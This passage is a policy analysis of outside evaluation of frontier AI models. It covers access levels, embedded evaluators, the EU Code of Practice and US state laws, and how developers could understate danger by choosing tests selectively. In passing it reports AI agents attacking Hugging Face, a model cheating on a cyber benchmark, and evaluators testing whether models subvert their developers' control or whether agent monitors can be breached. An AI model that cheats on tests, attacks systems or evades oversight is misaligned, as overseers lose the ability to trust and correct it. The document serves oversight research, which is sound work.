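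Deadlines are harder to get around. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but Charnock and colleagues found that outside evaluators had only a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. With three weeks or less, evaluators usually don't have time to rerun failed tests, let alone design new ones. A standard could schedule some reruns for after the release. These would come too late to prevent the release, but the developer would know that someone was going to check the results.

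### Access levels and disclosure tiers

Evaluators and developers mean different things by "access", so Charnock and colleagues propose three levels. Each one includes everything in the level before it:

| Level | Access to the model | Information about the developer's own evaluations | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Sending prompts and reading the answers and the model's written reasoning, with the option of switching safeguards off | Brief assertions, such as whether internal results conflict | At least 20 business days |
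| AL2 | Training the model on the evaluator's data, changing how it picks words, seeing the probabilities of its words | Detailed descriptions of methods | At least 20 business days |
| AL3 | Full view of the model's internal calculations | Full internal reports and transcripts | More than 20 business days |

They suggest AL1 for minor updates and low-risk models, AL2 for significant jumps in capability, and AL3 for the largest jumps or when the release decision depends on the results. They think developers could already offer AL2. AL3 carries the most risk for developers, because someone who can see the internal calculations may be able to reconstruct parts of the model.

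At AL1, an evaluator can bring its own tasks but learns too little about the developer's tests to repeat them. Repeating them requires at least the descriptions provided at AL2. Evaluators get transcripts of the developer's own runs only at AL3, though they can read these without seeing the model's internal calculations. Charnock and colleagues allow developers to combine levels, so a standard could require AL1 access to the model and AL3 information about the evaluations. Evaluators could then rerun the tests and check the transcripts, with much less risk of theft than under full AL3 access.

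The access levels say what evaluators receive. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* deals with what different readers may learn about a biological test. There are three tiers:

- The public sees the research question, the general method, the models tested, example tasks, the main findings and the limitations.
- Trusted networks, such as government agencies, vetted researchers and other developers, also see the full threat model, the detailed method and how the testers enhanced the model's performance.
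- Only parties that need it for a decision, such as the developer, the evaluator or a national security agency, see specific vulnerabilities and private question sets.

A member of the public could therefore read about a private virology test but not rerun it. An outside evaluator would need the elicitation details from the second tier and the questions from the third.

Many of the Forum's experts wanted developers to publish elicitation details, but there was no consensus. As a compromise, a developer might publish the hours its testers spent and share the details only with trusted readers. An effort record could work the same way, with budgets and staff time made public and the prompts restricted.

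The tier can also depend on the result. If a test shows that a model has crossed a danger threshold, the developer may publish little more than an overall risk level. This makes sense for security, but it lets developers disclose very little about the models that cause the most concern. Some of the Forum's experts want greater transparency when a developer claims that its model lacks a capability. Such a report contains fewer dangerous findings to withhold, and outsiders need the details to judge whether the testers tried hard enough to find the capability.

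### Attestations for withheld details

When a developer withholds details, an *attestation* can partly make up for it. An attestation is a signed statement in which an outside party confirms that it has seen the details and reports what it found. STREAM gives developers credit for attestations, but readers would learn little from one that someone "reviewed the questions".

METR's practice is more informative. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which concerns an Anthropic risk report, lists what METR saw beyond the public text: five passages that Anthropic had redacted, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR also tries to mark each conclusion in the review that relies on nonpublic evidence. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that the redacted information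 was not important to its conclusions except where noted.

A standard could require every attestation to include the same information, along with what the outside party asked for but didn't get and whether that party checked the logs or only read a summary.

Companies sometimes use the word "attestation" for their own statements. Charnock and colleagues mention that OpenAI once gave METR an attestation that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. METR could quote this claim but could not check it from the statement alone. A standard should call such a statement a developer's assurance and not accept it in place of an outside check.

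### Checks from 2025 and 2026

It is hard to find public examples of an outsider rerunning a developer's dangerous capability test and publishing both scores. The clearest cases either combine a rerun with new tasks or change the format of the original tasks.

CAISI did both kinds of check on DeepSeek V4 Pro, reproducing the GPQA-Diamond score and running other tests. Only the other tests showed that the model was further behind its American rivals than DeepSeek's results had suggested. A regulator that relied on the reproduced score alone would have concluded that DeepSeek's report was sound. Similarly, rerunning the virology test in OpenAI's single-answer format would probably have confirmed that o1 and o3 were tied, but SecureBio's harder version showed a difference between them.

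Neither case showed any sign that the developer had misreported a score. The difference came from the choice of test. Two cases can't show how common this is, but they suggest that regulators shouldn't spend their whole budget on repeating developers' tests.

The 2024 joint exercise by American, British and Singaporean institutes is still a good model for investigating a disagreement. The teams ran the same math problems but got different scores, and they needed each other's code and logs to explain why.

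Outsiders have more often checked a developer's reasoning. METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report that deals with models automating research and development. It then issued an updated review to cover changes it expected Anthropic to make, with an appendix on the differences between the two versions. Readers who had only the final versions couldn't tell what had changed during the review, so a standard should require this kind of record.

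In October 2025, METR also published a summary of its methodology review for gpt-oss, OpenAI's openly available models. Separately, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring and securing AI agents, and discovered several new vulnerabilities. This exercise tested safeguards rather than a model's capabilities, but it shows how much one person with access can find in that time.

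### The chance that a spot check finds a fault

Rerunning every evaluation would be expensive, so a regulator might select a few at random for an outsider to rerun. Suppose a developer reports 20 evaluations, two of them incorrectly, and the outsider reruns five. The outsider misses both errors only if they are among the 15 evaluations not rerun, which has a probability of 15/20 × 14/19, or about 55%. The outsider therefore finds at least one error about 45% of the time.

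If a developer misreports two of 20 results, an outsider who reruns five at random has about a 45% chance of catching at least one fault. To have at least a 90% chance, the outsider would have to rerun 14. But if the developer misreports two of 20 in each of four releases, and the outsider reruns five each time, the chance of catching at least one fault is about 91%. Spot checks therefore work better as a permanent arrangement than as a single test before release. Whether a 45% risk of being caught deters a developer depends on the consequences.

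This assumes that a rerun always exposes a fault. If chance variation or differences in setup hide it 40% of the time, a check of five evaluations finds a fault only about 28% of the time.

The Frontier Model Forum expects outsiders to concentrate on results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold. This can help a lot. If two of eight results near a threshold are faulty and the outsider reruns five of the eight, it has an 89% chance of finding at least one fault. But a developer that deliberately understates a dangerous score may move it well below the threshold, where targeted checks would miss it. A standard could combine targeted checks with a random draw, which the outsider would make only after the developer has submitted all its results. The developer would also have to list every evaluation it ran, because the outsider can't draw one that isn't listed.

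### What companies did with outside findings

Finding a fault protects people only if the developer acts on it. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* covers 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organizations published between March 2023 and August 2026. The researchers identified 1,120 findings, of which 211 were adverse, concerned a named model or developer, and described what might be a credible safety hazard under the developers' own frameworks. Of the 179 that also met the study's criteria for significant risk, 154 (86%) received no specific and proportionate public response from the developer.

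The researchers counted a response only if the company publicly documented a specific measure, such as a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and explicitly attributed it to the finding. A problem that a company fixed quietly would therefore be among the 154. The study shows that outsiders usually can't tell whether companies acted on these findings, not that companies ignored 86% of them. The researchers documented some uptake in government policy for just 40 of the 211 findings, and only one case involved binding action.

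A procedural standard could fix part of this problem with little effort by requiring each system card to list the adverse findings that outsiders sent the developer, along with what the developer changed in response or why it changed nothing. The outsiders could then test any fixes.

### Evaluators' independence

An evaluator that depends on a developer for money or future access has a reason to go easy on it. AEF-1 deals with this problem as well as with testing conditions. SecureBio, which helped write the standard, has published how it applies it:

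- It sometimes asks companies to cover the cost of an assessment, but never accepts funding that depends on the results, and it discloses funding in its public reports.
- It chooses its own methods and controls the analysis and the writing.
- It asks for versions of the model without safety filters or safety training, and states publicly if its access was insufficient.
- It lets developers see a report before publication and identify confidential business information, but not remove unfavorable findings.

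These are SecureBio's own descriptions of its conduct, and evaluators wrote AEF-1 for themselves. Disclosure would still improve on earlier practice. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) scored 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025, on a scale from 0 to 2, for how fully they described their context. The average was 0.35 for the evaluators' access and resources, and 0.15 for how they were chosen and paid. Only three reports, all developers' own papers, gave any information about selection and payment. The seven reports from METR, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute scored zero on this point. Those organizations may have been independent, but readers couldn't tell from the reports.

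The question became more urgent in September 2026, when Anthropic and then OpenAI promised to take in *embedded evaluators*, outsiders who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. Days later, more than 100 people, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, signed an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). It lists five conditions:

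1. The evaluators are independent. The company doesn't own or govern them, has no other significant business with them, and doesn't make payment depend on what they find.
2. The company takes in several organizations with different expertise and lets them report disagreements.
3. The evaluators publish their methods, findings and terms of access, with only narrow and temporary redactions.
4. The company can't retaliate against them for unflattering findings, and they have funding they can rely on if relations turn sour.
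5. They get the same access as the company's own highly privileged employees.

Stephen Casper co-wrote the Belfer study, the access-level paper and *Audit Cards*, and is also one of the signatories, so these four sources are not entirely independent.

### What embedded evaluators have been able to do

Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers, argues that evaluators need to be inside the company because some risks arise long before release. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives the example of the summer's attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, which tests of a finished model could not have caught.

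But access isn't the same as evidence (Brookings, *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence*, 2026). An evaluator could spend months in a developer's offices and learn nothing about whether its model can help make a virus. To produce evidence, evaluators need a specific claim to test and the right to publish what they find. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes organizing the work around the developer's own safety claims, which evaluators would try to verify or falsify in public reports. This would fit a procedural standard well, because the developer would already have written down its claims and decision rules.

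Anthropic's arrangement with METR comes closest to the letter's conditions. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced it in October and said METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have office space, company hardware and about the same access to systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, except for customer data, legally privileged information and the model's architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR can publicly question.

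Anthropic's other evaluators have weaker terms. Reuters reported that SecureBio, which is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, is in the lowest of three tiers, where evaluators need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio's own principles can't help readers if Anthropic refuses. Anthropic said it would consider better terms after the review. The consulting firm Accenture is also an evaluator, but Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* pointed out that Anthropic pays it directly and that the two already run a joint business group. That appears to break the letter's first condition.

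OpenAI named its first four assessors in November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months testing whether models try to subvert their developers' control. METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and the company Goodfire will study the internal workings of models. The assessment by Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, comes closest to checking documented results. According to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce staff will spend six weeks on site reviewing how well OpenAI's own alignment evaluations capture behavior such as deception.

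Critics said this fell short of the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages (Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026)). OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations existed yet, that assessors could ask to speak to more people, and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time.

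*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's terms, which show how such limits could affect a report. OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but not just because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can't publish anything it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines, Apollo may say so and explain how that weakens its conclusions, so readers would know that something was missing but not what it was.

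Employees may also be reluctant to talk. OpenAI dismissed three people that autumn for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information, and two of them said they believed they were dismissed over how they had communicated with outside evaluators. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI disputed this. Whoever is right, a standard could protect such conversations by stating in advance what employees may tell an evaluator.

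By the end of November, evaluators and companies had published more about the terms of these pilots than about any results. Apollo has promised two reports, which will include the questions it couldn't assess. The first phase of OpenAI's pilot focuses on alignment and safeguards, so it won't check the biological and cyber capability scores in the company's system cards. An outside specialist is checking Anthropic's biological conclusions, but under the terms that give the company the most control over publication.

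## Laws and codes that fix procedure, and the minimum they guarantee

Most outside checks in 2026 took place on terms the companies had agreed to and could have refused, whereas a law applies without their agreement. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois all have rules on how developers must assess severe risks from their most advanced models. None of these rules prescribes a test for biological or cyber capabilities, so they standardize procedure, though some fix far more of it than others.

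Such rules can set a minimum for the process or for safety itself. A *process floor* is the least a developer must do and record, such as running an evaluation before release and keeping the logs. A *safety floor* limits the danger. It might keep off the market any model that substantially helps novices make a biological weapon, however well the developer documented its tests. Banking rules set a comparable floor by requiring a minimum amount of capital regardless of the results of a bank's own risk model.

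### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", which it presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, lists four duties: evaluating the model, assessing and mitigating the risks, reporting serious incidents and keeping the model secure. For evaluations, Article 55 of the Act calls for "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art" but doesn't name any.

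The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to meet these duties. Signing is voluntary, and developers can demonstrate compliance by other appropriate methods, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. Independent experts drafted the part on severe risks, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces.

Before release, a developer that has signed the Code must evaluate its model for at least four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. For each risk, it must define measurable tiers of capability, including at least one that the model hasn't reached, and justify how it uses them to decide whether the risk is acceptable. It must also leave a safety margin for errors such as weak elicitation. The developer may go ahead only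 if the risks meet its criteria, but it chooses those criteria itself and can approve them as late as two weeks before release. Most of the testing may be over by then, so the Code doesn't ensure that the developer sets its criteria before it sees the results.

Appendix 3 of the Code requires evaluations to have internal validity, meaning that the results are accurate for the test setting, and external validity, meaning that they are a fair guide to how the model behaves elsewhere. Evaluations must also be reproducible, so that someone with the same data, code and conditions gets consistent results. Paskov, Berglund and Smith (2024) had proposed these qualities for EU evaluations when no quality standards existed. The Code lists examples of ways to show each quality, such as using large enough samples, repeating runs, describing how the test environment differs from the real world, or giving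 the code to the EU's AI Office. A developer can try to show them in other ways.

The rule on elicitation is firmer. Testers must get at least as much out of the model as the attackers in the threat model could, and must give it at least the tools it would have in normal use. If those attackers could make 50 long attempts at a cyber task, a developer that tested with one short attempt would fall below the minimum, even though the Code doesn't specify a number of tokens or attempts.

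The Code also requires independent outside evaluators, with two exceptions. The first applies if the developer searched early, for instance with a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody qualified. The developer must then allow for the extra uncertainty when judging the risk. The second applies if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. This means the model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, within a negligible margin of error, and there is no other reason to expect materially more risk.

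A reference model may predate the Code and never have gone through its process. OpenAI's o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all predate it, and Reed and colleagues found many gaps in their reports. Few new flagship models would score as low as those three. But a newer model can also become a reference once it has been through the full process, and a developer could then avoid outside evaluation for a series of later models that each look no more capable. Equal scores on a short test are weak evidence that a model is no more capable, and the Code does tell developers to allow for measurement error.

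#### What the AI Office receives

The developer reports all of this to the AI Office in a Model Report. The report must include every evaluation result relevant to the risks, with the tasks, scoring, elicitation and any human baselines. It must also state the foreseeable conditions under which the developer's case for release would no longer hold. This is close to the information missing from all three reports in 2025.

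The report must contain at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the AI Office can ask for more. Random selection prevents a developer from showing only its most favorable runs, but five samples can easily miss cheating. If a model cheated in 4.8% of runs, the minimum rate that CAISI found on CVE-Bench, five random samples would include a case of cheating only about 22% of the time, compared with about 91% for 50 samples.

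The Office gets the report by the time the model goes on the market, with no redactions except those required by national security law. The release doesn't need the Office's approval. A developer that the Office considers to be acting in good faith may deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if it provides an interim version. The interim version must give the developer's reasons for going ahead but needn't include the evaluation results, so the Office may be unable to check those reasons for the first three weeks. The public gets a summary only if publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. Developers must keep detailed records of the evaluations for at least ten years and hand them over on request.

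Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the underlying duties by requesting information, demanding access to a model or recalling it. The AI Act also allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), has been law since September 2025. Its main duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. These companies must publish and follow a framework describing how they approach ten matters, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities, safeguards and the use of outside assessors. With each new model, they must also publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results and the extent of any outside involvement.

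In its findings, the legislature calls for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting", but according to a California State Assembly committee analysis, the bill prescribes no particular standards for the disclosures. One framework could describe a plan to have three biologists try the model for an afternoon, and another could describe a trial with 200 novices. Both would describe an approach to assessing thresholds, but a regulator would have no more basis for comparing the results than before.

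The state receives little of the underlying record. Companies send its Office of Emergency Services reports of critical safety incidents and, normally every three months, summaries of the risks from their internal use of models. They can redact published documents to protect trade secrets or public safety if they explain the redactions and keep the original information for five years.

The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer that fails to publish a compliant report, makes a misleading statement about catastrophic risk or doesn't follow its own framework. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the maximum penalty for one violation is 0.2% of that revenue. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that enforcement will depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney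 General's own suspicions. The criticism is fair because SB 53 doesn't require audits, although it does protect employees who report violations.

Making promises enforceable also gives companies a reason to promise less. The developer that planned the trial with 200 novices would break the law if it ran out of time and released the model anyway, while the developer with the three biologists could easily comply. A company can also weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days, so critics would at least see what had changed.

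New York's RAISE Act originally went further. The version that the legislature passed in 2025 required developers to record their tests in enough detail for outsiders to replicate them. It also set a minimum safety standard by prohibiting the release of a model that would create an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December, having already agreed on changes with the legislature. She objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

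The amendment, reproduced in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repealed the earlier text and replaced it with rules modeled on California's. Neither the new transparency section nor the new reporting section requires replicable test records or prohibits dangerous releases. Developers must keep the unredacted information behind their published documents for five years, but a published summary may never have contained the prompts, logs or token limits needed to repeat a test. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421* (2026) still showed the April wording of the transparency section, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, when checked on 24 October 2026.

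New York's law still differs from California's in some ways. It requires the framework to describe "in detail" how the company handles each matter, and it allows 72 hours to report a critical incident, where California allows 15 days. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, a tenth of the original maximums, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. New York also bars large developers from operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement, but the items the law lists for that statement are names, addresses, owners and contacts. The state's financial regulator has broad powers to make rules and might use them to ask for better test records.

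### Illinois and the White House accord

Illinois's SB 315, signed on 6 July 2026, requires developers to publish a framework and transparency reports, as California and New York do. It is also the first US law to require annual compliance audits by an independent third party, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audits begin a year later (Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026)).

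While the bill was awaiting signature, Hoodline's *Illinois Puts Big AI on the Hot Seat* (2026) reported that companies would have to keep the unredacted audit reports for as long as a model is in use and for five years afterward. They would publish a redacted version and send copies to the state's emergency management agency and Attorney General, so the Attorney General would learn of a failed audit without waiting for a whistleblower.

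An auditor can find that a company skipped a test it had promised, or that the logs don't match the published summary. But the audit checks compliance, so if the framework promises only a weak test, a company that runs it faithfully should pass. An annual audit may also come too late. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 only two months after Opus 4.8, so by the time an auditor reports on one model, customers may already be using the next.

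Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI voluntarily accepted outside auditors when they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September 2026. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It has no legal force and so no penalty for companies that ignore it, but the state laws and the AI Act would still apply.

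### Which failures the rules stop

An assessment can fail to protect the public because the developer runs no test, keeps no usable record, uses a test that can't detect the danger, or finds the danger and releases the model anyway. The legal texts treat these failures very differently:

| Failure | EU Code | California and New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| No test at all | A breach | A breach if the developer's framework promised a test | The same, and an auditor may notice |
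| An undocumented test | A breach, because the AI Office must get a full account | The developer owes the public only a summary | The same, but the auditor may find that records are missing |
| An insensitive test | A breach if better methods were available | Usually allowed, unless the developer misleads people about the result | Usually allowed if the framework allows it |
| A dangerous result followed by release | A breach if the risk fails the developer's own criteria | A breach if the framework ruled out the release | The same, and an auditor may report it |

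The accord has no column because it makes none of these failures unlawful. A "breach" in the table doesn't mean that anyone would block the release. Developers don't need the AI Office or a state agency to approve their test results, so enforcement would usually start after the model was in use. A recall could then end access to a model that runs on the developer's servers, but it couldn't remove downloaded copies of an open-weight model.

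The EU Code comes closest to setting a minimum level of safety, since it includes a rule against proceeding when a risk is unacceptable. But each developer decides which risks those are. Suppose a model raises novices' success at a difficult laboratory procedure from 20% to 70%. One developer might treat any improvement over 30 percentage points as unacceptable without strong safeguards. Another might accept anything short of a model that guides a novice through an entire attack. The second developer could release the model and comply with its own criteria, and the Commission would then have to argue that the developer's justification was inadequate.

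New York's abandoned prohibition would have applied regardless of the criteria a developer chose. But the governor's complaint about specificity had some merit, because a company and a court could disagree widely about which risks are unreasonable. A minimum safety standard also depends on the tests, because a developer that tested its model with too few tokens might never find out that releasing it was illegal.

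### What "state of the art" and "appropriate" add

Insensitive tests are the hardest failure for a procedural rule to prohibit, and the Code addresses them mainly through its wording. It requires evaluations that are at least "state of the art", which it defines as the forefront of research, governance and technology, beyond best practice. Best practice is the method that developers of these models accept as best at the time. So a developer can't defend a poor test just by showing that its competitors use it too.

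The Code's state-of-the-art requirement can become stricter without anyone amending the Code, as happened with virology and cyber tests. Once SecureBio had published its recommendation to use the multiple-response version of the virology test, a developer would have had difficulty defending the easier single-answer version as state of the art. Likewise, a budget of 2.5 million tokens in cyber tests was reasonable until late 2025 but too small a year later.

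The phrase is weak, though, because it only compares a test with other existing tests. If nobody has a good way to measure whether a model can help with some step of an attack, the best available test may still miss the danger.

The Code's definition of "appropriate" can help here, because it requires a measure to be suitable and necessary for assessing or mitigating the risk. A test that can't detect a capability isn't suitable for ruling it out, even if it is the best one available. On this reading, the developer would have to treat the question of whether the model has the capability as open and allow a wider safety margin. But the definition doesn't settle the matter, because a developer could also argue that the best available test is all that anyone can reasonably ask for.

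Whoever applies these words must therefore decide what they require. It helps that the developer must be able to justify its choice of methods to the AI Office, but the Office needs people who can tell a good justification from a bad one. The experts who led the drafting of the chapter supported a proposal to expand the Commission's AI safety unit to 100 staff. It also helps if officials can point to independent guidance, such as published work by AISI or the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Where such experts disagree, as toxicologists did over BPA, "state of the art" is much harder to enforce.

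The state laws contain little that an official could use in this way. California and New York require a developer to describe how it incorporates industry-consensus best practices, and a developer may comply while describing a weak test.

### One assessment for several jurisdictions

A developer doesn't need to repeat its tests for each of these authorities. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the three state laws "substantially harmonized" and, in effect, a national standard. California and New York let developers put the required summaries in a system card. The EU asks for the most detail about the evaluations, so a developer could prepare one full record for the AI Office and draw the other documents from it:

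- The AI Office receives the Model Report, with an update at least every six months for the developer's most capable models, unless an exception applies.
- The public receives a system card with the summaries that the state laws require.
- State agencies receive separate summaries of the risks from internal use.
- From 2028, the auditor for Illinois checks the developer's compliance, for which the same evaluation records should be useful.

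The threat models need some adjustment because the laws cover different risks. California and New York define a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. They count cyberattacks only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight, while the EU also covers attacks by people using a model. A developer could assess both kinds of attack and report the results separately. It would also have to assess internal use, which can begin well before a model goes on the market.

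A published procedural standard would make this easier. California and New York require frameworks to describe how the developer incorporates national and international standards, and the Code recognizes that developers may be able to rely on international ones. If NIST's draft became such a standard, a developer that chose to adopt it in binding terms in its framework would violate both states' laws by ignoring it. This would not bind other developers.

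Sharing a record falls far short of the OECD system for chemicals, in which countries have to accept one another's studies. California and New York can accept compliance with a designated federal rule in place of compliance with their own rules, but only for incident reports. The AI Office could reject an assessment that California regulators had not objected to. If every authority relies on the same assessment, a test that fails to detect a dangerous capability would mislead all of them, so it would make sense for at least one to commission a different test.

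## How a developer could comply and still understate danger

A developer can keep complete and honest records and still understate how dangerous its model is. It chooses which attackers to consider, which tasks to use, where to set the threshold, what to compare the score with, how hard to try, and which version to test. Suppose it always picks the option most likely to give a reassuring result, then truthfully writes down what it did:

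| Choice | A version that complies | Record that would expose it | Reader who would have to notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow threat model | Only beginners working alone | The attackers and routes to harm that the developer left out, with its reasons | A specialist in biological weapons or cybercrime |
| Insensitive tasks | A test on which strong and weak models score the same | The score of a model already known to have the skill | An evaluator who knows the other tests of that skill |
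| High threshold | Concern starts only above the best expert's score | The argument for the threshold, beside the scores of ordinary practitioners | A regulator who can compare thresholds between developers |
| Flattering baseline | A comparison with hand-picked specialists, or only with the previous model | How the developer recruited the specialists, and scores going back several models | An analyst who reads the earlier system cards |
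| Modest but disclosed effort | Five attempts at each task, with 2.5 million tokens per attempt | Scores at several budgets, and the settings the developer discarded | An evaluator who can afford longer runs |
| Favorable moment or version | An early version, tested months before release | Dates and hashes for the tested and the released weights | An outsider with access to both versions |

Most of these readers have to compare the record with something outside it, such as another test or another developer's threshold. Someone who only checks that every field is filled in would find nothing wrong.

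A narrow threat model may be the hardest to notice, because the reader has to think of an attacker whom the developer doesn't mention. If the developer considers only beginners working alone, it may truthfully report that they failed even with the model's help, though a group with one trained microbiologist might have succeeded. Barnett and Thiergart expect that covering every route to harm will be especially hard when the attackers might include states. A standard can at least require the developer to name the attackers it left out.

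Some of the other choices have precedents. McCaslin and colleagues cite research on developers that reported results only for models with their safeguards switched on. Such a model looks less dangerous than it will be once someone finds a way around the safeguards. They also mention companies that compared their new models with outdated scores from competitors, which made the new models look better. In a dangerous capability assessment, a developer would gain from a comparison with the strongest rival, because its own model would then look less dangerous.

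### Reporting the lowest of five scores

A developer can also try several tests and report the one with the lowest score. Suppose a model's true score for some skill is 65%, and the developer has five test designs that experts would consider equally good. Each design gives the right answer on average, but any single result misses by a random amount. These errors are independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 8 points. If the developer tries n designs, then on average

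lowest score = true score − cₙ × 8

Here cₙ is how many standard deviations the lowest of n random draws falls below the mean on average. For five draws it is 1.163, so the lowest score understates the capability by about 9.3 points. The last column below assumes that the developer treats any score below 60% as ruling the skill out:

| Designs tried | Average understatement | Chance that the lowest score is below 60% |
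|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points | 27% |
| 2 | 4.5 points | 46% |
| 3 | 6.8 points | 60% |
| 5 | 9.3 points | 79% |
| 10 | 12.3 points | 95% |

The developer could get these results without inventing or altering anything. It could publish the prompts, logs and a confidence interval for the design it reports, and an outsider who reran that design on the same questions might well confirm the score.

Listing every design with its score removes most of the problem. A reader can then average the five scores. That average has an expected value of 65% and a standard deviation of 3.6 points, so it has about an 8% chance of falling below 60%. If the developer lists all five designs but publishes only the lowest score, the reader can still add back 9.3 points. This correction is right on average, but it is less precise, with a standard deviation of 5.4 points, and the reader must know how much the designs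 vary. If the developer tried five designs but discloses only three, the reader's corrected score will be 2.5 points too low on average.

Averaging is the right correction only if the differences between designs are due to chance. If one design scored higher because it used better tools, that score is closer to what an attacker could achieve, and the average is too low. With five designs, chance alone would put the highest and lowest scores almost 19 points apart on average. So developers should publish all the scores and explain what differed between the designs.

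Real test designs also aren't fully independent. Two designs that share questions will often be wrong in the same direction, so a developer gains less by choosing between them. With a correlation of 0.5 between the scores, picking the lowest of five would understate the capability by 6.6 points instead of 9.3.

Preregistration and complete logs make it harder for a developer to omit a design it ran, but they don't help if it never runs the other four designs. It may already know from testing earlier models which design tends to produce low scores. It can register that design, run it once and truthfully report that it tried nothing else.

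### What banks did with their own risk models

It isn't known how often AI developers choose tests this way, but banks have had a similar freedom for much longer. A bank must fund part of its lending with its own capital so it can absorb losses. The required amount is a percentage of its *risk-weighted assets*, in which riskier loans count for more. Since the Basel II rules of 2007, banks have been able to estimate these risks with models they design themselves. The models have to follow common rules, and a supervisor has to approve them. A lower risk estimate means the bank needs less capital.

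The Basel Committee's *Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP)* (2013) shows how much estimates of a loan's risk depended on which bank made them. The Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, asked 32 large banks from 13 jurisdictions to assess the same loans to governments, banks and companies. The banks mostly agreed on how to rank the borrowers by risk but disagreed on how risky each one was. When they estimated what share of a loan they would lose in a default, the middle half of their estimates covered a range 25 to 35 percentage points wide for many of the governments.

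The Committee then calculated how each bank's capital ratio would change, from a starting point of 10%, if the bank used the median estimates instead of its own. One bank's ratio would fall to 7.8%, and another's would rise to 11.8%. For 22 of the 32 banks, the ratio would change by no more than one percentage point. The calculation assumes that the banks would treat their other loans of the same kinds in the same way.

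AI developers could likewise agree that one model is more dangerous than another but disagree about whether either crosses a threshold. The Basel Committee also warned that an outlier isn't necessarily wrong. Governments and large banks rarely default, so some banks had supplemented the limited data with expert judgment. There is even less data on catastrophes caused with the help of AI.

Standardizing more of the method removed only part of the variation between banks. In a second report from the Basel Committee's *Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP)* (2013), this one on trading, 17 banks calculated the risk of identical portfolios. The capital requirements for the two most diversified portfolios had a standard deviation of 24 to 30% of the mean. When the Committee recalculated one of the main risk measures with three modeling choices held constant, including the length of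 the data period, the variation fell by about a third. The rest came from how the banks had reconstructed past profits and losses on the portfolios. The Committee didn't want all banks to use identical models, because that could make the financial system less stable.

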